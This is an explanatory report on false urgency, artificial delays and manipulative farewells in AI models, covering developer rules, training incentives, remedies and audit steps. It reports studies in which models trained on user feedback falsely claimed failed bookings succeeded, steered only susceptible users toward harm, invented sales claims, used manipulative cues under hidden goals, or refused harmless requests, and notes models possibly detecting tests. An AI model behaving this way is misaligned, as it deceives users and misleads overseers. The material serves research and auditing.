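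Honesty is the more relevant principle for such a shop. OpenAI lets models depart from the truth only as a "last resort", to protect confidential information or when a user is acting in bad faith to extract it. An invented sale deadline fits neither exception. OpenAI also forbids models from steering users towards the model's own agenda, including through "psychological manipulation", and from forming relationships that weaken people's desire for human company. The rule on relationships covers a companion that presents itself as a replacement for friends, but it is less clear whether it covers one that pleads for ten more minutes.

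These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of those revisions list no changes to the rules, apart from unspecified minor edits. In March 2026, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.3 Instant to make less use of one engagement tactic, "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…".

### Why added delay slips through

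None of these rules prohibits real reasoning, an honest fare deadline, a true medical warning or a pause that users chose. The table compares how the rules apply to the other three cases.

| Rule | Answer held back for 9 seconds | Empty "analysing" label | Invented expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm |
| EU consumer law | Possible but hard to prove | Arguable | Always banned |
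| Digital Services Act | Probably not in a private chat | Probably not in a private chat | Mostly left to consumer law |
| FTC's ban on deception | Possible but hard to prove | Arguable | Banned |
| State companion laws | No | No | Rarely |
| Anthropic's rules for Claude | No, if other software adds the delay | Only if Claude writes the label | Yes, if Claude can tell it is false |
| OpenAI's rules for its models | No, if other software adds the delay | Only if the model writes the label | Yes, if the model can tell it is false |

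Developers' rules don't cover added delay because they govern the model, while the surrounding software decides when text appears. Anthropic says its honesty principles concern only Claude's own assertions. It also wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, which would rule out invented deliberation written by Claude but not an animation added by an operator. OpenAI comes closest to treating delay as a drawback when it notes that generating tokens can use up a user's time and money, and tells models to keep such side effects small. That could count against a model that pads its reasoning to look thorough, but not against a buffer that holds back finished text, because the buffer generates no tokens.

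The laws cover interfaces, but regulators would struggle to show that a short pause changed anyone's decision. Tan and colleagues measured what people thought of slower answers, not whether they bought anything or followed any advice as a result. A rule aimed at deliberate delays themselves would avoid that problem. It could require companies to disclose any delay longer than, say, one second and let users turn it off, with an exception for safety checks such as a pause before a large payment.

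## How assistants could be trained to avoid false urgency

A model can pick up urgent or clinging language during training even if nobody asks for it, because such language can earn higher scores. Experiments have shown this for related habits, such as lying about a booking, but none counted invented deadlines separately. The remedies researchers have tried helped only partly, and those aimed most directly at false urgency are still proposals. Training also cannot remove a delay that other software adds after the model writes its answer.

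### Where the habit could come from

A language model first learns to predict text that includes a great deal of advertising. *EvoEmo* (2025), which describes a way to make AI agents better at haggling, argues that models have already learned phrases such as "limited time offer", so optimisation only has to find the prompts that bring them out. Companies can strengthen this tendency by training a model on real sales conversations, as with the agent in *Selling in the Wild* (2026). If the sellers often mentioned deadlines, the model may learn to mention them even when there are none.

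Developers also ask people to compare replies, then train the model to write more replies like the ones those people prefer. A rater who reads "the price goes up tonight" usually can't check it, and may find the reply more useful for including it. People are also poor at spotting manipulation in conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used scripted manipulative tactics, and 80% of them flagged none of its manipulative replies. Joshi and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on human ratings can lead models to recommend products despite having negative or uncertain information about them.

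Training leads to false urgency most directly when it rewards purchases or time spent. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring wording more likely. If a sale or a longer chat raises the score, sentences that help bring it about will become more common, even if they are false.

Something similar can happen without retraining the model. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes a shopping system that chose between urgency, value, social proof and novelty for each message, based on how customers had responded before. It reportedly raised the click rate by 12.5%. Software like this could keep requesting urgent messages for the people who respond to them, even if the developer had trained the model carefully.

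### What models learned from users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error hidden from them. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

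An invented deadline could earn a reward in the same way, because the user cannot check it and reacts before finding out the truth.

In another task, users described temptations such as drug use, and some of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them to give in, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected this change. A shopping assistant might similarly learn to hurry only the customers who give in to pressure.

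Training on real users' reactions has also made assistants more likely to say goodbye. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a reply with a heart. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

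| Outcome | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version that gave these reactions more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. A reward for long chats would probably have the opposite effect, since training reinforces whatever tends to come just before the reward.

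Meta has also tried a signal closer to time spent. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. One program predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes. The researchers concluded that such signals were too easy to game for direct use in reinforcement learning. They used the prediction only to help rank example replies for training, though a reply that ended on a cliffhanger could still rank well.

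*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) tested several rewards for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, on simulated users. Rewarding long messages from users brought out more distress. Rewarding only users' agreement produced 95% of the predicted gain in return visits that a mixture of 26 signals did, so a company tracking only return visits could hardly have told the two apart. But with the agreement reward, users wrote less and showed less insight.

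Zhu and colleagues tested a model trained on the mixture with real users for three weeks, with about 6,700 people in each group. The model raised the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and positive feeling. However, the reward still included return visits, and the reported measures cover users' reactions, not whether Ash urged people to stay when they were leaving.

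### Training to sell and persuade

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches. Each model wrote two pitches per product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the model learned from the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but false or misleading claims became slightly more common in all four combinations of model and method. For example, one pitch for a watch case mentioned a "silicone" material that was not in the product description.

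The increases were small. Llama's rate rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60% with the second method, or from about 23 to 27 of 1,024 test products, a difference that could easily be chance. The other model, Qwen, became less truthful but gained almost nothing in sales, so the results do not show that sales consistently rise as honesty falls. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama's sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred its new pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

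Stronger evidence that making models more persuasive can make them less accurate comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in experiments with 76,977 participants. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also lowered the accuracy of the models' claims. These findings may not apply to shopping, and inaccurate claims do not necessarily convey urgency.

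The closest result to an invented deadline is in *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a test of how well models sell. Its sales agents occasionally offered discounts that were not in their scripts, even though they were explicitly told to follow the scripts.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A shop trains its assistant with a reward that adds the purchase rate to a quality score, giving them equal weight. Adding the false line "The price goes up tonight" raises purchases from 20% to 24% and lowers the quality score by 0.02:

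change in reward = (0.24 − 0.20) − 0.02 = +0.02

Training therefore favours the line, although nobody asked for it. Suppose the shop adds a checker and subtracts 0.1 from the reward whenever it catches the line:

change in reward = 0.02 − 0.1 × share caught

Training discourages the line only if the checker catches more than one case in five, since at exactly one in five the gain is zero. A larger penalty would lower this threshold but can cause other problems. The next table adds a vaguer line that the checker often misses and a true deadline that it sometimes flags by mistake.

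| Line | Purchases | Quality | Share flagged | Net change, penalty of 0.1 | Net change, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The price goes up tonight" | +0.04 | −0.02 | 50% | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Baseless: "These tend to go quickly" | +0.03 | −0.01 | 10% | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| True: "The price goes up tonight" | +0.04 | +0.02 | 15% | +0.045 | −0.015 |

If the penalty for false urgency is small, the assistant learns to stop lying outright about urgency but still hints at it vaguely. A large penalty removes both behaviors, but it also teaches the assistant not to mention real deadlines. Making the checker better at identifying false urgency would help more than increasing the penalty.

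Taking purchases out of the reward would also work. The false line would then lower the reward by 0.02 even without a checker.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

The sales experiments suggest that written instructions alone are weak protection. Williams and colleagues tested a stronger use of written principles by having a second model check each conversation against a list of them and remove harmful conversations from the training data. They also tried a general instruction to look for harm, a five-point harm scale, and training the model against the flagged replies, which is close to a reward penalty. These filters often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering could stop the model from lying, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking, much as the vague hint survives in the worked example.

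Williams and colleagues used their principles only to filter data, while Anthropic uses its principles for Claude, which forbid creating false urgency, to train the model. None of this therefore shows that Anthropic's principles are ineffective.

Mixing in general safety examples helped less. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, the model kept much of its harmful behaviour. It did score better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

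Keeping engagement out of the reward has more support. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the version with no weight on hearts said "bye" least often and was the most helpful. But developers can still select for engagement when they choose which model to release. Meta compared new versions of its characters by how much people used them. A shop that always releases the version with the highest sales will also favour urgent language, though less strongly than if it trained the model on sales for thousands of steps.

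An assistant can also pick up false urgency from the conversations used to train it. Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the program that scored replies, but the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 because the model copied the style of earlier messages. An assistant trained on pushy sales chats might stay pushy without any reward for it. Meta used a program to remove repetitive phrases such as "mind blown" from training data, which cut their use in live chats by 60%. A similar filter could find "only two left", but it couldn't tell whether the claim was true.

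After training, a checker that warns users about manipulation can also help. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, brief warnings during the chat reduced how often people followed manipulative recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. The checker covered five kinds of manipulation, but not urgency.

### Remedies that are still proposals

Paired examples would teach a model to tell true deadlines from invented ones. In both examples, a customer asks whether to buy today. In one, the shop's records show that the offer ends at midnight, and the preferred reply includes that deadline. In the other, the records show no end date, and the preferred reply doesn't mention a deadline. Since only the records differ, the model could not succeed just by avoiding the word "tonight". A third version with no records would teach it to say that it doesn't know whether there is a deadline.

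Goodbyes could have pairs too. The assistant would delay a departing user only if it had left out something important.

Such pairs are more specific than the safety data that Williams and colleagues used, so they might work better, but this is untested for urgency. A model could also learn to treat any date in the shop's records as correct, even a false one.

Developers could also train models to refuse when an operator asks them to invent scarcity. If an operator tells the assistant to say that only two items are left and the records show 400, the assistant should leave out the claim and keep helping the customer. When the assistant can't check an operator's stated deadline, it could say "the shop lists this offer as ending tonight". This makes the source clear, but a false deadline may still hurry the customer, and only the operator or someone who checks the offer later can correct it.

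Han and colleagues suggest another way to combine rewards. A developer could count users' reactions only when a reply is already very helpful, instead of always adding them to the reward for helpfulness. A shop's assistant would then get no reward for a sale unless its reply passed a test of accuracy. This would stop a large gain in sales from outweighing a small loss of quality, but only if the test could recognise a false deadline.

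### When the danger or deadline is real

Training against urgent language could make a model understate real urgency. A user who mentions court papers due on Friday needs to hear that the date matters, and a medical emergency still calls for an urgent warning.

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, models rewarded for user approval learned to leave out the harmful consequences of things users were considering, because reassuring replies got better ratings. But caution in training can go too far. Two of the 15 versions of Meta's characters refused more than 30% of harmless requests in one set of tests, though later versions improved.

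The right amount of urgency depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose, as an invented figure, that missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as giving a needless warning. Urgent advice is then worthwhile whenever:

probability of an emergency × 50 > probability of no emergency × 1

This is true above a probability of 1 in 51, or about 2%. A sale deadline doesn't justify urgency at such a low probability, because missing a discount does far less harm. Even at 2%, the assistant should not claim that an emergency is certain. It can say that the symptoms are probably harmless but need checking now because there is a small chance they are dangerous.

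Developers would need training examples of real emergencies and deadlines as well as invented ones, and would need to score false alarms and missed warnings separately. A single score for less urgent language would also reward a model for leaving out warnings that people need.

### Delay is set outside the model

Training can change how long a model takes to answer. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on the mixed reward with reinforcement learning, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. At 1.3 tokens per word and 25 tokens per second, the extra words would take about seven seconds to appear.

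Training can also shorten a wait. Zhu and colleagues first improved replies by generating several drafts and picking the best, but the system had to finish every draft before showing any text, which ruled out live voice conversation. They then trained the model to write the preferred kind of reply directly, so that it could appear word by word.

Artificial delay is different because the serving software adds it after the text is generated. The text is the same with or without the delay, so a reward based on the text is also the same.

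A product rule should require the software to show text as soon as it is ready and has passed any safety checks, apart from brief delays to smooth the display. A "thinking" label would disappear when the thinking stopped. If the designer wanted a pause, the screen would show the reason, such as "Your answer is ready. Take ten seconds to write down your own first", next to a "Show it now" button. Users could turn these pauses off in the settings.

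The button would let people skip a pause that might help them, so an operator could reasonably require the pause before a high-risk action, as long as it told people it was doing so. No experiment has yet tested this complete rule, but a company could adopt it without retraining its model.

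## How to audit timing and urgency

The main benchmarks of chatbot behaviour do not show how often assistants invent deadlines or how long products hold back finished answers. Auditors could identify invented deadlines by checking offers when they are made and again after they are due to expire, and could measure delays by comparing when text was ready with when it appeared. Finding out whether these cues change what people do is harder and takes large experiments, because users often follow a chatbot's steering without noticing it.

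### What existing benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers run on many models in the same way. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for dark patterns. Its 660 prompts, some written by the researchers and the rest by language models, are meant to bring out six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's brand, befriending users to retain them, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing what a text says while rewording it. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, and three of those models judged all the replies. On average, 48% of the conversations contained a dark pattern.

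Kran and colleagues left fake urgency and fake scarcity out of their six patterns, explaining that language models rarely use countdowns or time-limited offers and that scarcity usually concerns products, not conversation. They add that an app built on a model could still introduce urgency, and that testing for false scarcity would need specially written scenarios. For other patterns they left out, such as hidden subscriptions, they say researchers would have to test the whole application. An audit of a countdown beside a chat window also needs to cover the whole application.

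These are fair reasons to leave urgency out of a test of bare models, but they are not evidence that urgency is rare in products. DarkBench had no prompts designed to reveal it, and its prompts on retaining users don't cover goodbyes, since in them the user asks the model for friendship or comfort.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger project, but none of the 26 benchmarks it combines is about urgency or response times. It turns those benchmarks into 809 measures and uses a language model to play the user in 48,540 chats with ten models, each lasting up to six turns. Urgency appears in the method as a tactic of the simulated user, who might mention an enrolment deadline to get the model to choose a course for them.

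The closest measure checks whether a model avoids inviting the user to come back or keep talking. Models passed in only one of 60 chats (1.7%), which covered three scenarios, two age groups and ten models. However, an ordinary offer of more help might count as a failure. The simulated users were also trying to provoke failures, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against treating the rates as estimates for everyday use.

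In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted eight manipulative cues in Gemini 3 Pro's replies, one of which was false urgency or scarcity. Across nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with the model. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common cues.

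However, the study counted cues only in the policy discussions, because the researchers had checked their automated judge only on that subject. An invented deadline is less useful in an argument about a petition than in an investment recommendation. The study also covered only text, so it provides no evidence about response delays.

### Step 1: Time the replies

An auditor with access to a company's servers should record four moments for each reply: when the request arrived, when the first piece of the answer was ready, when any safety check finished, and when text appeared on the screen. Suppose, with invented figures, that these came at 0, 1.4, 1.9 and 9.0 seconds, and that sending the text to the user took 0.1 seconds:

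unexplained delay = 9.0 − 1.9 − 0.1 = 7.0 seconds

The company would then have to explain those seven seconds. The software that Tan and colleagues wrote to delay replies and log users' actions is public, so researchers could adapt it for practice runs.

The log should also show whether any "thinking" or "analysing" label stayed up after the answer was ready.

The auditor should send easy and hard questions at busy and quiet times, since genuine delays vary with difficulty and traffic. If nearly every reply takes nine seconds, including the answer to "What is the capital of France?", someone has probably set a minimum delay.

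### Step 2: Check every deadline

The next step is to collect every statement about time or stock, including vague ones such as "these are selling fast", and compare each one with the seller's records from the same day. The auditor should then return after the deadline, as Mathur's team did with countdown timers in online shops. Using a new account as well as the original one is useful because an assistant may remember the first visit or make a personal offer.

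An auditor who returns only once can miss a misleading deadline. If a sale ends on Sunday night as stated but starts again on Tuesday, a shopper who hurried on Sunday gained very little. Several visits over a month would reveal the pattern.

The auditor should also count real deadlines that the assistant failed to mention, such as the last day for returning a faulty laptop.

This step needs no human participants, and even a result of zero is informative. If an auditor finds no false deadlines in a random sample of chats, the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

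3 ÷ number of chats

Finding no invented deadlines in 300 chats suggests that they occur in fewer than 1% of chats. That is reassuring for a small shop, but an assistant with a million sales chats a month could still invent thousands of deadlines.

### Step 3: Say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues sent prepared farewells to companion apps after four exchanges. An audit should add longer conversations and accounts with weeks of history, since an app may treat established users differently. It should also vary the reason for leaving, because an assistant has less excuse to continue after "My bus is here" than after "I think I'll log off now".

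A fixed script can sound odd if it doesn't fit what the assistant has just written, while a free conversation may never reach the situation being tested. ImpactBench compromises by giving the simulated user goals for certain turns but letting it choose its own words. When chats were repeated, paired chats differed on 6.1% of judgements about whether they had met the scenario's goals, compared with 18.9% when the simulated user had no turn-by-turn goals. In a farewell test, the goals could be to say goodbye at the fifth turn and again at the sixth if the assistant resists.

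Some test chats should give the assistant a good reason to delay the user from leaving, such as a medicine warning it has not yet given. The auditor can then distinguish useful final messages from teasers and pleading.

### Step 4: Give the model a sales target

An assistant that behaves well by default may behave differently when an operator instructs it to pursue sales. The auditor should run the same shopping conversation with several sets of operator instructions: a neutral set, one with a sales target, one with a sales target and a request for urgency, and one with an instruction to claim low stock when the records show plenty.

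Akbulut and colleagues made a similar comparison. When they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people, 8.8% still did. An audit that tested only explicit requests for manipulation would miss the manipulative cues that the model uses without being asked.

### Step 5: Test the cue on real decisions

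These four steps show what a product does, but not whether it influences anyone. How often a cue appears is a poor guide to its effect. In the policy discussions, when the model was told to manipulate people, the share of its replies with manipulative cues more than tripled, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. In the investment task, it did become better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards.

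A matched-content test can isolate the effect of one urgent sentence or one delay. Researchers should record price comparisons and refunds as well as purchases.

The decision should involve real money. In the investment task, people believed they could either keep a bonus of about a dollar or stake it on the strategy they had chosen. A dollar is much less than the price of a holiday, but it gives people some reason to think about their choice. The sentence about urgency should also be true wherever possible. If a shop ends half of its offers on Friday, researchers can randomly vary whether the assistant mentions that deadline.

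### Step 6: Compare different users

The auditor should compare novices with experienced users, older people with younger ones, and distressed users with calm ones. Results from one country may not apply in others. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the other two countries they studied.

Simulated users can show whether an assistant treats people differently. In ImpactBench, models avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults. But they were 20 points less likely with teenagers to offer emotional support while avoiding language that could build dependence, such as declarations of affection. The 20-point figure comes from only 30 chats per age group, so it is not a firm estimate, but it justifies further investigation.

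A simulated user can't show how a real teenager would respond. It may also change the assistant's behaviour, since Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated people than with real ones.

It would be wrong to pressure distressed users just to measure the damage. An auditor can instead simulate a distressed user to see what the assistant writes, then use the company's existing records to check whether real users in similar conversations stayed longer, spent more or asked for refunds.

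### Why asking users is not enough

The *AI Watchdog* experiment suggests that a cheaper audit, asking users whether they felt pressured, would miss a lot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues divided 150 participants into five groups of 30, and a chatbot sent each person ten manipulative messages. One group got no help. Two learned about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. In the last two groups, a cartoon dog barked when a separate program detected manipulation. One group could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

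Only dismissible warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering, from 71.7% to 53.7%. In one decision, the chatbot favoured the more expensive and worse-rated of two hotels. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings.

Yet these people's reports were almost the same as those of the group without help. They flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, compared with 3.7% in the other group. When asked afterwards how present such tactics had been, they gave an average rating of 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5. An auditor who relied on these reports would have concluded that the warnings had no effect.

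People could also recognise a tactic and still go along with it. They flagged 14% of messages in which the chatbot posed as a person, the highest rate for any kind of message, but followed the suggestions in 73% of such messages. They flagged 4% of messages that used flattery and followed the suggestions in 77%.

Urgency was not one of the five tactics, and "only two left" may be easier to spot than a compliment. The choices also had no real consequences, and the groups were too small to rule out modest differences in awareness. Still, the results are a good reason for an audit to treat people's choices as the main outcome and their impressions as extra information, because an assistant could change what many people buy without any of them feeling hurried.

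### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that half of customers accept an offer, and that an urgent sentence raises this to 55%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting that rise, a comparison needs:

people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The table shows the smallest difference that groups of various sizes can reliably detect when acceptance is around 50%.

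| People per group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 30 | 36 points |
| 80 | 22 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,560 | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points |

The experiments on delayed replies and false countdowns had groups of about 80. Experiments of that size would miss a true five-point rise in acceptance about nine times in ten. Even if both groups accepted the offer at the same rate, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 15-point fall to a 15-point rise.

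Asking each person to make several decisions reduces the number of people required. This is partly how the *AI Watchdog* experiment detected an 18-point difference with only 30 people per group. Each person faced ten steered choices, and people's average rates of following the chatbot had a standard deviation of about 19 points. With the same spread, detecting a five-point difference would take:

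people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 19² ÷ 5² ≈ 226

People may learn to ignore the cue after seeing it several times, so the experiment could underestimate its effect on a single large purchase. Researchers could analyse everyone's first decision separately, but that would again need about 1,560 people per group.

Comparing types of users requires even more people. If each person made one decision, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups to test whether urgency raises acceptance by five percentage points more among older people than younger ones.

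### What an outsider can measure

Outsiders can do much of this work without the company's help, but they usually can't prove that a delay was artificial or see what an operator told the model.

| Question | What an outsider can do | What the company's records add |
|---|---|---|
| How long do users wait? | Time many requests | Waits for all users, at all hours |
| Is the wait artificial? | Look for clues | When each answer was ready |
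| Is a deadline false? | Return after it expires | Stock levels and planned end dates |
| How does the assistant answer goodbyes? | Use test accounts | Replies to long-standing users |
| Did the operator ask for urgency? | Test the model with invented instructions | The real instructions |
| Does the cue change choices? | Run an experiment on a copy of the product | Randomised tests with real customers |

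Some artificial delays are visible from outside. If the finished text reaches the browser before it appears on the screen, the browser's record of network traffic will show the gap. If the server holds the text back, an outsider sees only a long wait, but can send the same question to the same model through the developer's programming interface and compare the times. A large difference suggests an artificial delay but doesn't prove one, because the chat product may also search the web, load the user's history or run extra safety checks.

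The same differences limit the benchmarks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested models through programming interfaces and warn that a product's instructions, memory and safeguards may substantially change the interaction. Kran and colleagues could not test the private instructions inside commercial chatbots.

The auditor also needs to check company records, since a server could log an answer as "ready" only when it releases the text. To do this, the auditor can send their own requests, note the exact times and compare them with the log.

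Audit results might not reflect ordinary use if a company treats the auditor's account differently or a model detects that it is being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine how far the models they tested had detected this. Auditors can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts and varying their wording, and can reduce it further by checking a sample of real conversations, with users' permission.

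### Cost, changing products and disputed labels

The first four steps need no participants, and an auditor who finds no urgency cues or unexplained delays can stop there and avoid the cost of an experiment with 3,120 people. Large retailers already run randomised tests to see which messages sell more, and also recording refunds and later complaints would cost them far less than a new study. A small shop could rely on published experiments about the cue and check only whether its own deadlines are true.

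Products also change quickly, so an audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Auditors should therefore record the date and model version with every result and repeat the cheap tests after each update. A few dozen timed questions a day might have revealed OpenAI's accidental cut to ChatGPT's "Extended" thinking setting much sooner. The expensive experiments should stay useful longer, because they measure how people react to a sentence or a pause, whichever model produced it.

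The hardest objection is that people disagree about what counts as manipulation, and so do the models used to judge it. The 48% rate in DarkBench matches GPT-4o's judgements, but on the same replies Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements gave 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gave 32%. When several human experts reviewed the same ImpactBench chats, pairs of them agreed 70% of the time on whether the assistant had suggested a break or a limit, but only 44% of the time on whether it had helped a learner step by step.

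Timing and urgency are easier to judge than flattery because many of the questions have factual answers, such as whether an offer ended on Friday or when the text of a reply was ready. Vague hints and replies to goodbyes still require judgment. At least two people should rate each of these without knowing which product it came from, and the auditor should publish examples of their disagreements. The report can then count false statements separately from disputed pressure, so that disagreement over a phrase like "these tend to go quickly" doesn't cast doubt on the number of invented deadlines.
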